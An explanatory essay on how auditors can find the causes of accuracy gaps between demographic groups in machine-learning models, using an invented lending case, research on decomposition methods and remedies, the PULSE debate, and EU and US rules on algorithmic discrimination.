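An auditor who finds that a model is less accurate for one group can't tell the cause from the size of the gap. A dataset audit, which checks only the training data, can reveal too few examples, lopsided labels and some spurious correlations. It can't identify the cause on its own, because the same data can produce different gaps in different models. For example, ResNet-18 widened gaps that LeNet narrowed. Bell and Sagun therefore recommend adding a model audit, which measures how the trained model behaves for each group. Tailoring data collection to the results is hard with standard, ready-made training sets, because the best mix of data for one model may not suit another.

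A gap in accuracy between groups does not prove that a model is badly built. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) showed that even the best possible predictor, trained on unlimited and representative data, generally performs unequally across groups that differ in their features or base rates. To find the cause of a gap, an auditor has to change one thing at a time and measure the gap again.

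### Seven tests on an invented case

In an invented case, a lender predicts whether applicants will repay. It has equal numbers of training examples from groups A and B, and its model is right about 92% of group A and 84% of group B. The lender could run these tests:

| Test | Question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat training with several seeds | Is the gap larger than the variation between runs? | Computing time for about ten runs |
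| Compare joint with separate training | Does sharing a model widen the gap? | Group records, and enough examples to train on each group alone |
| Fit learning curves by group | Would more data help? | Enough data to train on subsets of several sizes |
| Add or re-measure features | Is information missing or inaccurate? | New measurements for past applicants |
| Check labels against a second measure | Do the records misstate one group's outcomes? | Independent evidence of the outcome |
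| Swap the architecture or optimiser | Does the gap depend on the model? | Computing time to tune each alternative |
| Retest the deployed version | Did later changes affect the gap? | Access to the exact system in use |

The lender first trains the model ten times, changing only the random seed. The gap averages 8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain it. Repeated runs on the same data don't show whether the applicants in that data were unusual. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes data uncertainty from uncertainty about the choice of model and its parameters. The lender can estimate part of the data uncertainty by resampling its training and test applicants.

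Next, the lender trains ten models on each group alone. Their predictions are correct for 91% of group A and 86% of group B. This gap is 5 points, compared with 8 under joint training, so the amplification factor k is 1.6. If the separate gap also varies by 1.5 points between runs, the difference between the two average gaps, each taken over ten runs, has a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The 3-point increase is then good evidence that joint training widens the gap. Joint training also appears to lower group B's accuracy by 2 points. These results don't identify the cause, which could be a preference for simple patterns, a hidden correlation or different true rules in the two groups.

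This test is unreliable when one group is small. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025), separate classifiers did no better than a joint model on HAM10000, a collection of skin images with unequal group sizes. A separate model trained on too few examples makes the smaller group look harder to classify than it is. This raises the estimated gap and lowers k, which can hide amplification.

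The lender then trains the joint model on subsets of increasing size and fits a learning curve for group B. The curve levels off at 87%, so more data of the same kind could add about 3 points to group B's accuracy, and a gap of at least 5 points would remain if group A stayed at 92% or above. The 87% is an extrapolation, and the lender can't tell from it whether the limit comes from the features, the model or the labels.

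To test the features, the lender obtains past applicants' rent records and retrains. Group B's accuracy rises to 90%, so the 87% limit applied only to the old features. This is evidence that information was missing, but it doesn't show that the gap has closed. If the rent records also raise group A's accuracy to 95%, a 5-point gap remains.

Sometimes the information is available but is recorded inconsistently. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) took a model for predicting hospital readmissions from an academic hospital and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 in one subgroup. Their method flagged the number of emergency visits, which they found the two hospitals extracted differently. After they corrected this discrepancy, differences in patients' features no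 longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

The lender scored every model against the same repayment records, so none of its results so far shows that these labels are right. If the records contain more errors for group B, the rent data might be helping the model predict those errors. The lender can compare the records with bank statements for a random sample from each group, although the statements may contain errors too. An auditor with any reason to doubt the labels should make this comparison first.

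An easier first check is to measure how well a model can predict people's group from their features. Wrong labels are less of a concern when the groups are hard to tell apart. For the medical images in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, that meant an AUC below 0.9, a threshold that may not apply to loans.

The lender can also train other kinds of model, such as decision trees and a neural network, and tune each one separately. If all of them have about the same gap, the cause probably lies in the features or labels they share. If one has a smaller gap, the choice of model matters, but two architectures differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which property is responsible. A less accurate model may have a smaller gap only because it performs badly for both groups.

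Finally, the lender runs its test applicants through the deployed system, including its compression, decision threshold and any instructions. It can count how many decisions change in each group without labels, but it needs labels to tell whether the new decisions are worse. This test cannot explain a gap that existed before deployment.

The lender also has to repeat this test, because applicants change. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used simulated patients to test automatic alarms for widening gaps. At their reference setting, the alarms caught 40 of 48 planted changes, after an average of about 3,000 patients. They also went off falsely 27 times, always in simulations that used the same one of the three random seeds. An alarm tuned on one population may therefore work badly on another.

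The lender has reason to start with the rent records, which raised group B's accuracy by 6 points. Separate models would add about 2 points and more data about 3. These gains may overlap, so the lender can't add them up. It should also measure k again after adding the rent records, since the joint model may no longer widen the gap.

### Methods that split a gap into parts

Retraining is expensive, so researchers have also developed ways to analyse the errors of a finished model. Pfohl's team compares a group's accuracy with that of the whole population, after reweighting the population to resemble the group in some respect V:

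T = accuracy in the group − reweighted accuracy in the population

Each person's weight is proportional to the chance that someone with their value of V belongs to the group. If T is zero, differences in V account for the group's result.

Suppose the lender's original model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 75% of self-employed ones in both groups. If 15% of group A and 55% of group B are self-employed, the groups' accuracies are 92% and 84%, and T is zero for both. Job type accounts for the whole gap. But self-employed people could be hard to predict because their incomes fluctuate or because the model fits them badly, and T would be zero either way. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't separate these explanations. On US census data, the features accounted for more of the differences between racial groups when the task was predicting income than when it was predicting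 public health insurance.

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) separates errors that consistently go in one direction from errors that are more scattered. An essay-scoring model might mark non-native speakers too low every time, or mark some accurately and others arbitrarily. In simulations with 500 essays, the better version of the method correctly classified 89% of the purely one-sided errors and 83% of the purely scattered ones. Debelak calls the scatter "variance", but it includes irreducible error, so more training data may not reduce it.

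*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) divides a gap among the features the model uses, so that their contributions add up to the whole gap. An auditor can use this to find a suspicious feature. Removing a feature with a large contribution might not help, though, because the model might then rely on other features that carry the same information.

A method that identifies only one cause is riskier because it can miss a second. Roy and colleagues built a test to distinguish a model's reliance on misleading features from wrong labels. It replaces the suspect features of the disadvantaged group with typical values from another group and measures how much the predictions change. It also compares the size of the errors inside and outside the disadvantaged group. In simulations with at most one cause, the test was right in all 144 cases. When both causes were present, it identified only the model's reliance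 on misleading features in 21 cases and only wrong labels in the other 27, so it missed one cause every time.

When the team gave the test the wrong features to examine, it missed all 48 problems that came from the model. It reported no material disparity in 36 cases and attributed the other 12 to the labels. The test also requires matched data with no planted disparity for comparison, which a real auditor would not have.

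### Small, overlapping and unrecorded groups

An audit can miss a large gap if it has too few test cases. To detect a gap between 92% and 84% accuracy four times out of five, the lender needs about 255 test applicants from each group. To detect a gap between 92% and 89% as often, it needs about 1,500 from each. In Debelak's simulations with 500 people, the better method detected a planted gap 32% of the time when the smaller group had 50 members and 91% of the time when it had 100.

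When a group is very small, even the most lopsided result may not be convincing. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it has a one in eight chance of rejecting all three members of a group even if it treats everyone alike. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how lopsided the decisions must be, at each group size, before a test can show a disparity.

An audit can miss a large gap when a group is small, so a result that isn't statistically significant is not evidence of equal treatment. In Roy's simulations, error rates differed between age groups by an average of 11 percentage points, but the difference was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the test could reliably detect only differences of about 33 points or more. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling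 such cases unresolved and reporting the group's size, the confidence interval and the smallest detectable gap. An auditor who still suspects harm can then examine how the organisation makes its decisions and which features it uses.

A gap may also affect only people who belong to a particular combination of groups. Debelak simulated a scoring model that penalised only boys who wrote about one topic, and the better method found this every time. When the model penalised a topic regardless of sex, but boys and girls tended to choose different topics, the method identified the true cause in only 66% of simulations.

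When an audit compares many small combinations of demographic traits, which one has the worst result is partly a matter of chance. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared ordinary models trained on US census data with different seeds and samples. In 58% of the relevant comparisons, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy differed between the two runs. An organisation should check that a result is stable before directing a remedy at one combination.

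Many organisations don't record the attributes an auditor needs. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that regulators are increasingly interested in using inferred race where they can't obtain the real records. Using inferred race can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the lender's software assigns 20% of each group to the other one, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The measured accuracies are then 90.4% and 85.6%, so the 8-point gap looks like 4.8 points. If the two kinds of mistake are related, the measured gap could be too small or too large.

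The right grouping also depends on the purpose of the audit. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of software that detects toxic comments. Dialect may explain its errors better than race does, but a legal audit may still require results by race.

An auditor can sometimes calculate limits on a gap without linking individual records. If 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to group B and the model makes 100 mistakes, group B's error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Further information, such as each postcode's results and mix of groups, can narrow the range. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) finds all the combinations of groups and outcomes that are consistent with separate datasets.

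Missing group labels can also affect which remedy an audit recommends. Tomar hid some or all group labels from the training methods and used fixed rules to choose the best of five methods. The choice differed from the one made with complete labels in 37.3% of comparisons, but it also differed in 53.8% of comparisons between two runs that both had complete labels. The reruns also used different samples of data, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an auditor who published only the first would make missing labels look more disruptive than they were. Tomar measured results using the true group labels, so the study doesn't show how accurately an auditor could measure a gap without them.

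### Matching the remedy to the cause

The tests are useful because different causes call for different remedies.

| Cause | Sign in the tests | Fitting remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | The weaker group's learning curve is still rising | Collect more examples from that group |
| Spurious correlation | Errors are concentrated in cases that break the pattern | Collect more such cases or give them more weight |
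| Preference for simple patterns | k is above 1, and the gap changes with architecture or training time | Change the model or its training, or add examples from the harder group |
| Different rules in each group | Models with group-specific parameters do better | Use partly separate models, or add a feature that captures the difference |
| A rule kept simple on purpose | Restoring an omitted feature helps the weaker group | Restore the feature |
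| Missing or noisy features | The curve levels off, and a new or better measurement raises it | Collect that measurement |
| Misleading labels | Predictions match the records but not a second measure | Correct or replace the label |
| Training choices and chance | The gap varies widely between seeds or optimisers | Retune, and use results by group to choose a model |
| Compression or privacy protection | The gap grows only in the compressed or private version | Use more bits, or tune the private training separately |
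| Language model design | The gap changes with the tokeniser, fine-tuning data or instructions | Change that component |

The wrong remedy may only waste money, as when the lender collects more of the same records after group B's curve has levelled off, but it can also do harm. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing a dataset often fails to remove the unwanted link between variables and can interfere with other remedies, such as regularisation. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), a method that reduced gender and race bias increased education bias by 75.5%, while a different method reduced it by 30.7%.

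Applying a remedy to everyone can harm people who had no problem before. Singh's team took a model from Nebraska that predicts health insurance coverage and applied it in Louisiana, where it was less accurate. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730 but made predictions worse for some subgroups. An update limited to the affected subgroup and the demographic features reached 0.748, although the confidence intervals for the two updates overlapped.

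The groups an auditor is worried about may be the wrong ones to use when correcting the model, according to *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025). For example, if a model misses collapsed lungs in women because it relies on chest drains, balancing the data between patients with and without drains could help women more than balancing it between women and men.

An organisation can also try to equalise the groups' results without finding the cause. If the lender reversed about one in ten of its decisions about group A at random, that group's accuracy would fall to 84% and the gap would disappear, but nobody in group B would be better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods permit this "levelling down" because they aim only to reduce the difference between groups, and making one group's results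 worse does that as well as improving the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down, which means imposing losses on the better-served group that aren't needed to help anyone else. In cancer screening, for example, missing more cancers in one group to match another group's rate helps no patient. The researchers also argue that levelling down shows a lack of concern for the people it affects and conflicts with theories of justice that prioritise the worst-off or require that everyone has enough. Someone who values equality for its own sake could still defend it, but after considering several defences of this kind, they conclude that such arguments can rarely justify it in practice.

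In Tomar's experiments, one method set a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise error rates. It narrowed the gap between combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-off combination. Part of the fall arose because the method aimed for balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-off combination.

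Separate thresholds don't always do this much harm. In all 48 of Roy's simulation runs, they narrowed the gap while being required to keep overall accuracy at 96% or more of its original level on the data used to set them. The team also reports no loss of AUC, but AUC doesn't depend on the thresholds, so this result can't rule out levelling down.

Mittelstadt's team would instead require a minimum level of performance for every group. If the lender requires at least 88% accuracy, a model that scores 84% for both groups fails and one that scores 92% and 90% passes. If the lender considered only the gap between groups, it would choose the first model. The lender would still need the rent records to meet the minimum, because with the old features, more data would raise group B's accuracy only to about 87%.

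### Could one remedy serve for several causes?

In *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, Mehta (2025) argues that different kinds of bias can have equivalent effects on a model, and that developers can transfer remedies between them. If so, an auditor could measure the size of the problem and choose a proven remedy without establishing the cause. Mehta measures bias by I(Ŷ; A | Y), how much the model's guess Ŷ reveals about an attribute A once the label Y is known. Under certain assumptions, two biases with similar values should lead to similar accuracy for the worst-off group.

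The paper also gives a formula for converting a spurious correlation into an imbalance. When the two labels are equally common, it is

r ≈ (1 + α) / (1 − α)

Here α is the difference between the two labels in how often the attribute appears, and r is the ratio of the labels among examples with the attribute. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures each of waterbirds and landbirds, and 950 of the waterbirds but 50 of the landbirds appear against water. Then α is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and r is 19 because waterbirds outnumber landbirds 19 to 1 in the water pictures. In this example, the formula describes the same counts in two ways, so it makes sense that one remedy, adding pictures of landbirds on water, reduces both the correlation and the imbalance.

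Mehta reports that remedies transferred between supposedly equivalent problems came within 2.6 percentage points of remedies trained from scratch. Some of the evidence is hard to interpret. One transfer is from CelebA photographs to census records, but the theorem assumes that both problems have the same kind of input, and it is unclear how a network trained on photographs could process census records. The paper also reports a 3.7-point difference in worst-group accuracy between these two datasets, but its results for ordinary training, 47.2% and 71.2%, differ by 24 points.

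The benchmarks centre on imbalance and spurious correlation, so they don't show that remedies transfer to problems with labels or missing features. Mehta's measure could miss a biased label. A model that perfectly predicts a health system's recorded spending would score zero, even if the records understate one group's needs. Two lenders could also have the same 8-point gap, one because it has too few examples from group B and the other because it lacks rent records. Giving group B's examples more weight might help the first lender but would not give the second the missing records.

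Mehta's argument is more convincing once an audit has narrowed the cause to data imbalance or spurious correlation. The auditor can then try the same few remedies in either case and keep the one that gives the worst-off group the highest accuracy on new data.

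## Who is responsible, and what the rules require to be checked

If an audit finds that the data alone probably caused a gap, whoever collected them is responsible for fixing it. If the model's design probably contributed, the people who trained, chose and deployed the model share that responsibility. Researchers argued about this publicly in 2020, and lawmakers have since placed the duty to check at different points.

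### A blurred photograph of Barack Obama

PULSE is a program that turns a pixelated picture of a face into a sharp one. Many different faces look the same once pixelated, so PULSE searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate and picks one that would match the picture if pixelated. In June 2020 someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned a picture of a white man.

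Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. The Gradient, an online magazine, collected the replies. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected that researchers can't attribute harms to dataset bias alone. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause, and listed features, architecture, the training objective and deployment as other causes. But he maintained that the data explained PULSE's results, and that choosing one standard type of network over another would not make a system favour certain types of people.

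The evidence on PULSE partly supports both sides. Its makers also blamed the data. When they trained it on more diverse pictures, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, so some errors remained. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann kept the same StyleGAN model but started the search from different random points, which produced more varied faces from the same picture of Obama. The search method therefore mattered too, although one picture can't show how much.

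Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, blamed the loss function. He predicted that a model trained on the whole US population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, but might make more people look Black if it minimised absolute error. He may have had the direction wrong. Suppose a model must guess one skin brightness for all the matching faces, and 70% of them have a value of 0.8 and 30% have 0.3. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.65, and absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.8, which is the majority's value. The loss function changes the result in this example, but absolute error favours the majority more.

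### The best case for blaming the data

A network's architecture contains no list of social groups. If two groups had exactly the same distribution of features and labels, any model without group membership as an input would have the same expected accuracy for both. Such a model can therefore have higher expected accuracy for one group only if the data differ between groups.

This argument is correct, but the difference in the data doesn't determine the size of the gap. On the same 30 tasks, ResNet-18 tended to widen gaps and LeNet narrowed them. If a cause is anything that changes the gap when everything else stays fixed, the choice of network is also a cause.

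Data can also differ between groups without being faulty. The philosophy paper *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) gives an example that involves no machine learning. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order but were slow to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer for classes to start. The list of names was accurate, so there was no data error to correct, but the boards could have assigned pupils at random instead.

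Stinson separates where a bias arises from who is to blame for it. People can collect a biased dataset without acting irresponsibly, and programmers with good intentions can build a biased model. Someone who knowingly creates an unreasonable risk is reckless, while someone who should have known about the risk but didn't is negligent. Researchers have now published many examples of gaps between groups that remain after the data is balanced, so a developer who never checked for one can less plausibly claim ignorance.

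### Hooker's argument for changing the design

The best-known reply to the data view is a 2021 essay by Sara Hooker, who had also led the pruning experiments on CelebA. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Hooker argued that design choices such as training length and the use of differential privacy can affect accuracy for under-represented groups. Changing the design can be less of a burden than resampling or reweighting the data, which requires developers to know in advance which sensitive features cause the harm and to have complete labels for those features and all their proxies.

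Design changes are worth trying early, but they may not be enough. RandAugment, for example, needs no group labels in training, but developers still need some to check whether it helped. A better optimiser also would not supply information that a lender never collected, such as rent records.

Focusing only on design would repeat the mistake of focusing only on data. Black et al. (2023) note that fairness methods often have little practical effect and can worsen the disparities they are meant to reduce. Earlier researchers attributed this problem to intervening at only a few points in development.

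### Is balancing the data a defence?

Suppose a company sells balanced training records to a software supplier. The supplier trains several models and sells a bank the one with the best average accuracy. The bank then compresses the model and sets the threshold for approving loans.

Checking the data before training is not enough, because later choices can also make a model unfair. The supplier may have passed over an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups, and the bank may have widened the gap when it compressed the model or set the decision threshold. The supplier therefore needs to measure results by group after training, and the bank needs to measure them again on the version it uses.

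Bell and Sagun warn against reducing bias to under-representation and spurious correlation. A developer who rules out both may wrongly conclude that nothing is left to fix. The gaps in Bell and Sagun's FairFace experiment remained after they equalised how often the network saw each race in training, as LeCun had recommended for categories in general.

"We balanced the data" is a weak defence on its own. It is stronger if the developer also measured the finished model's results for each group, tried reasonable alternatives and acted on the findings. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, similarly allow a court in a discrimination case to consider the quality and results of any anti-bias testing and how the employer responded.

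Sometimes it is better not to use a model. Stinson discusses a 2016 paper in which Wu and Zhang tried to predict criminality from photographs of faces, using convictions as the label. Convictions partly reflect whom the police suspect and whom courts convict. Balanced data and a better network would only make the model predict those decisions more accurately. An organisation might also reject a model that can't reach an acceptable accuracy for some group, unless the existing process treats that group worse.

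### The European Union: data first, then accuracy

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

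Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model released in November 2027 for years, even if the model doesn't meet these requirements. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

*Article 10*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires training, validation and test data to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers, the companies that develop or sell the system, must examine the data for possible biases and take steps to prevent them. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which could expose a proxy label, such as health spending used to represent need. The article also mentions "relevant design choices", but in a list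 of practices for managing data, so it may not cover the choice of optimiser or architecture.

Other articles cover the finished model. Article 9 requires testing before release against measures chosen in advance. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions.

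*Article 13*, also published by the Commission, requires the instructions to include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". If a credit model classifies 92% of one group correctly and 84% of another group of the same size, the provider could report only the overall 88% and argue that results by group were not appropriate. None of these articles sets a maximum gap between groups, though separate EU laws against discrimination still apply.

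Providers often need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to measure a gap. The 2026 regulation lets them use such data to detect and correct bias when no other data would do, and extends this permission to the organisations that use the systems. It took effect in July 2026, so providers can begin testing before their other duties start. They can't pass the data to other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These limits protect privacy but could make it harder to repeat an audit or hire an outside auditor.

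### The United States: outcomes, with less federal enforcement

US discrimination law has often started from outcomes. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, even if no one intended it to. In employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the applicant first shows that a practice causes such a disadvantage. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the same purpose.

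Federal agencies have been withdrawing from such cases since 2025. The National Consumer Law Center traces this to Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The old provision dated from 1977. According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB reasoned that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a trait and that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action.

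The CFPB's revised rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act took effect on 21 July 2026. It is still illegal for lenders to treat applicants differently because of their race. But if a model that is not given applicants' race rejects far more Black applicants than white ones, the CFPB no longer treats that difference alone as a violation of the Act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to challenge the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws, so some lenders still face claims based on outcomes.

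States have moved in different directions. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, which a mortgage industry group is challenging in court. Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. That law would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), its replacement drops both duties and relies mainly on disclosure, starting on 1 January 2027. Applicants may learn that a system helped to decide their case, but no one is required to check the system for gaps between groups. The new law also clarifies how to assign fault in cases under existing discrimination law, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service.

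New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Like demographic parity, this ratio doesn't measure accuracy, so a tool can have a ratio of 1 for every group and still make far more mistakes about one of them. The law also sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

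| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Data, model or outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | Start on the same dates | Model, with results by group only "when appropriate" |
| Title VII (US employment) | In force, with less federal enforcement | Outcomes, then alternatives, if someone brings a case |
| Regulation B (US credit) | Disparate impact removed in July 2026 | Differences in treatment |
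| New Jersey disparate-impact rule | Under challenge in court | Outcomes |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Starts in January 2027 | None of these, mainly disclosure |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Outcomes, through a yearly audit |

### Should developers have to look for a fairer model?

Equally accurate models can treat groups differently. This is called model multiplicity, and it matters most at the last step of a disparate-impact case. If a bank could have used an equally accurate model with a smaller gap in approval rates, accuracy doesn't justify the model it chose. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that such models may be common, although their method was optimistic.

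A rejected applicant can rarely find a less discriminatory alternative without the training data or the model. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Kim, Black and their co-authors therefore propose requiring developers to search for one. Developers often train many models anyway, so comparing their results across groups may take little extra work. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had already directed lenders to look for less discriminatory versions of their credit scoring models.

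One objection is that a search has no natural end, because a developer can always train another model. A law could require only a reasonable search, for example among the settings a developer already tunes.

A long search can also select a model that looks fairer only by chance. Suppose 20 models all have a true gap of 8 points, and each measured gap has an independent random error from the test data, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On average, the smallest measured gap will be about 6.7 points, although no model is better than the others. Developers would need to confirm the result on new data.

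The duty could also target the wrong gap. Disparate-impact cases usually concern who gets selected, whereas many causes of unfairness affect accuracy. A bank could equalise approval rates by approving more people from one group who will default, and those borrowers might be worse off.

The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument has some support in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in who passed. But the Court also wrote that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to provide a fair opportunity for everyone. Comparing models before any of them has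 scored an applicant is closer to designing a test than to discarding its results. Courts could still object if a developer chose a model solely for its effect on racial groups.

A search also requires data on applicants' groups. US mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but lenders generally may not ask for it when people apply for other kinds of credit. A credit card company would have to infer race from details such as names and addresses, and errors could hide part of the gap it was trying to reduce.
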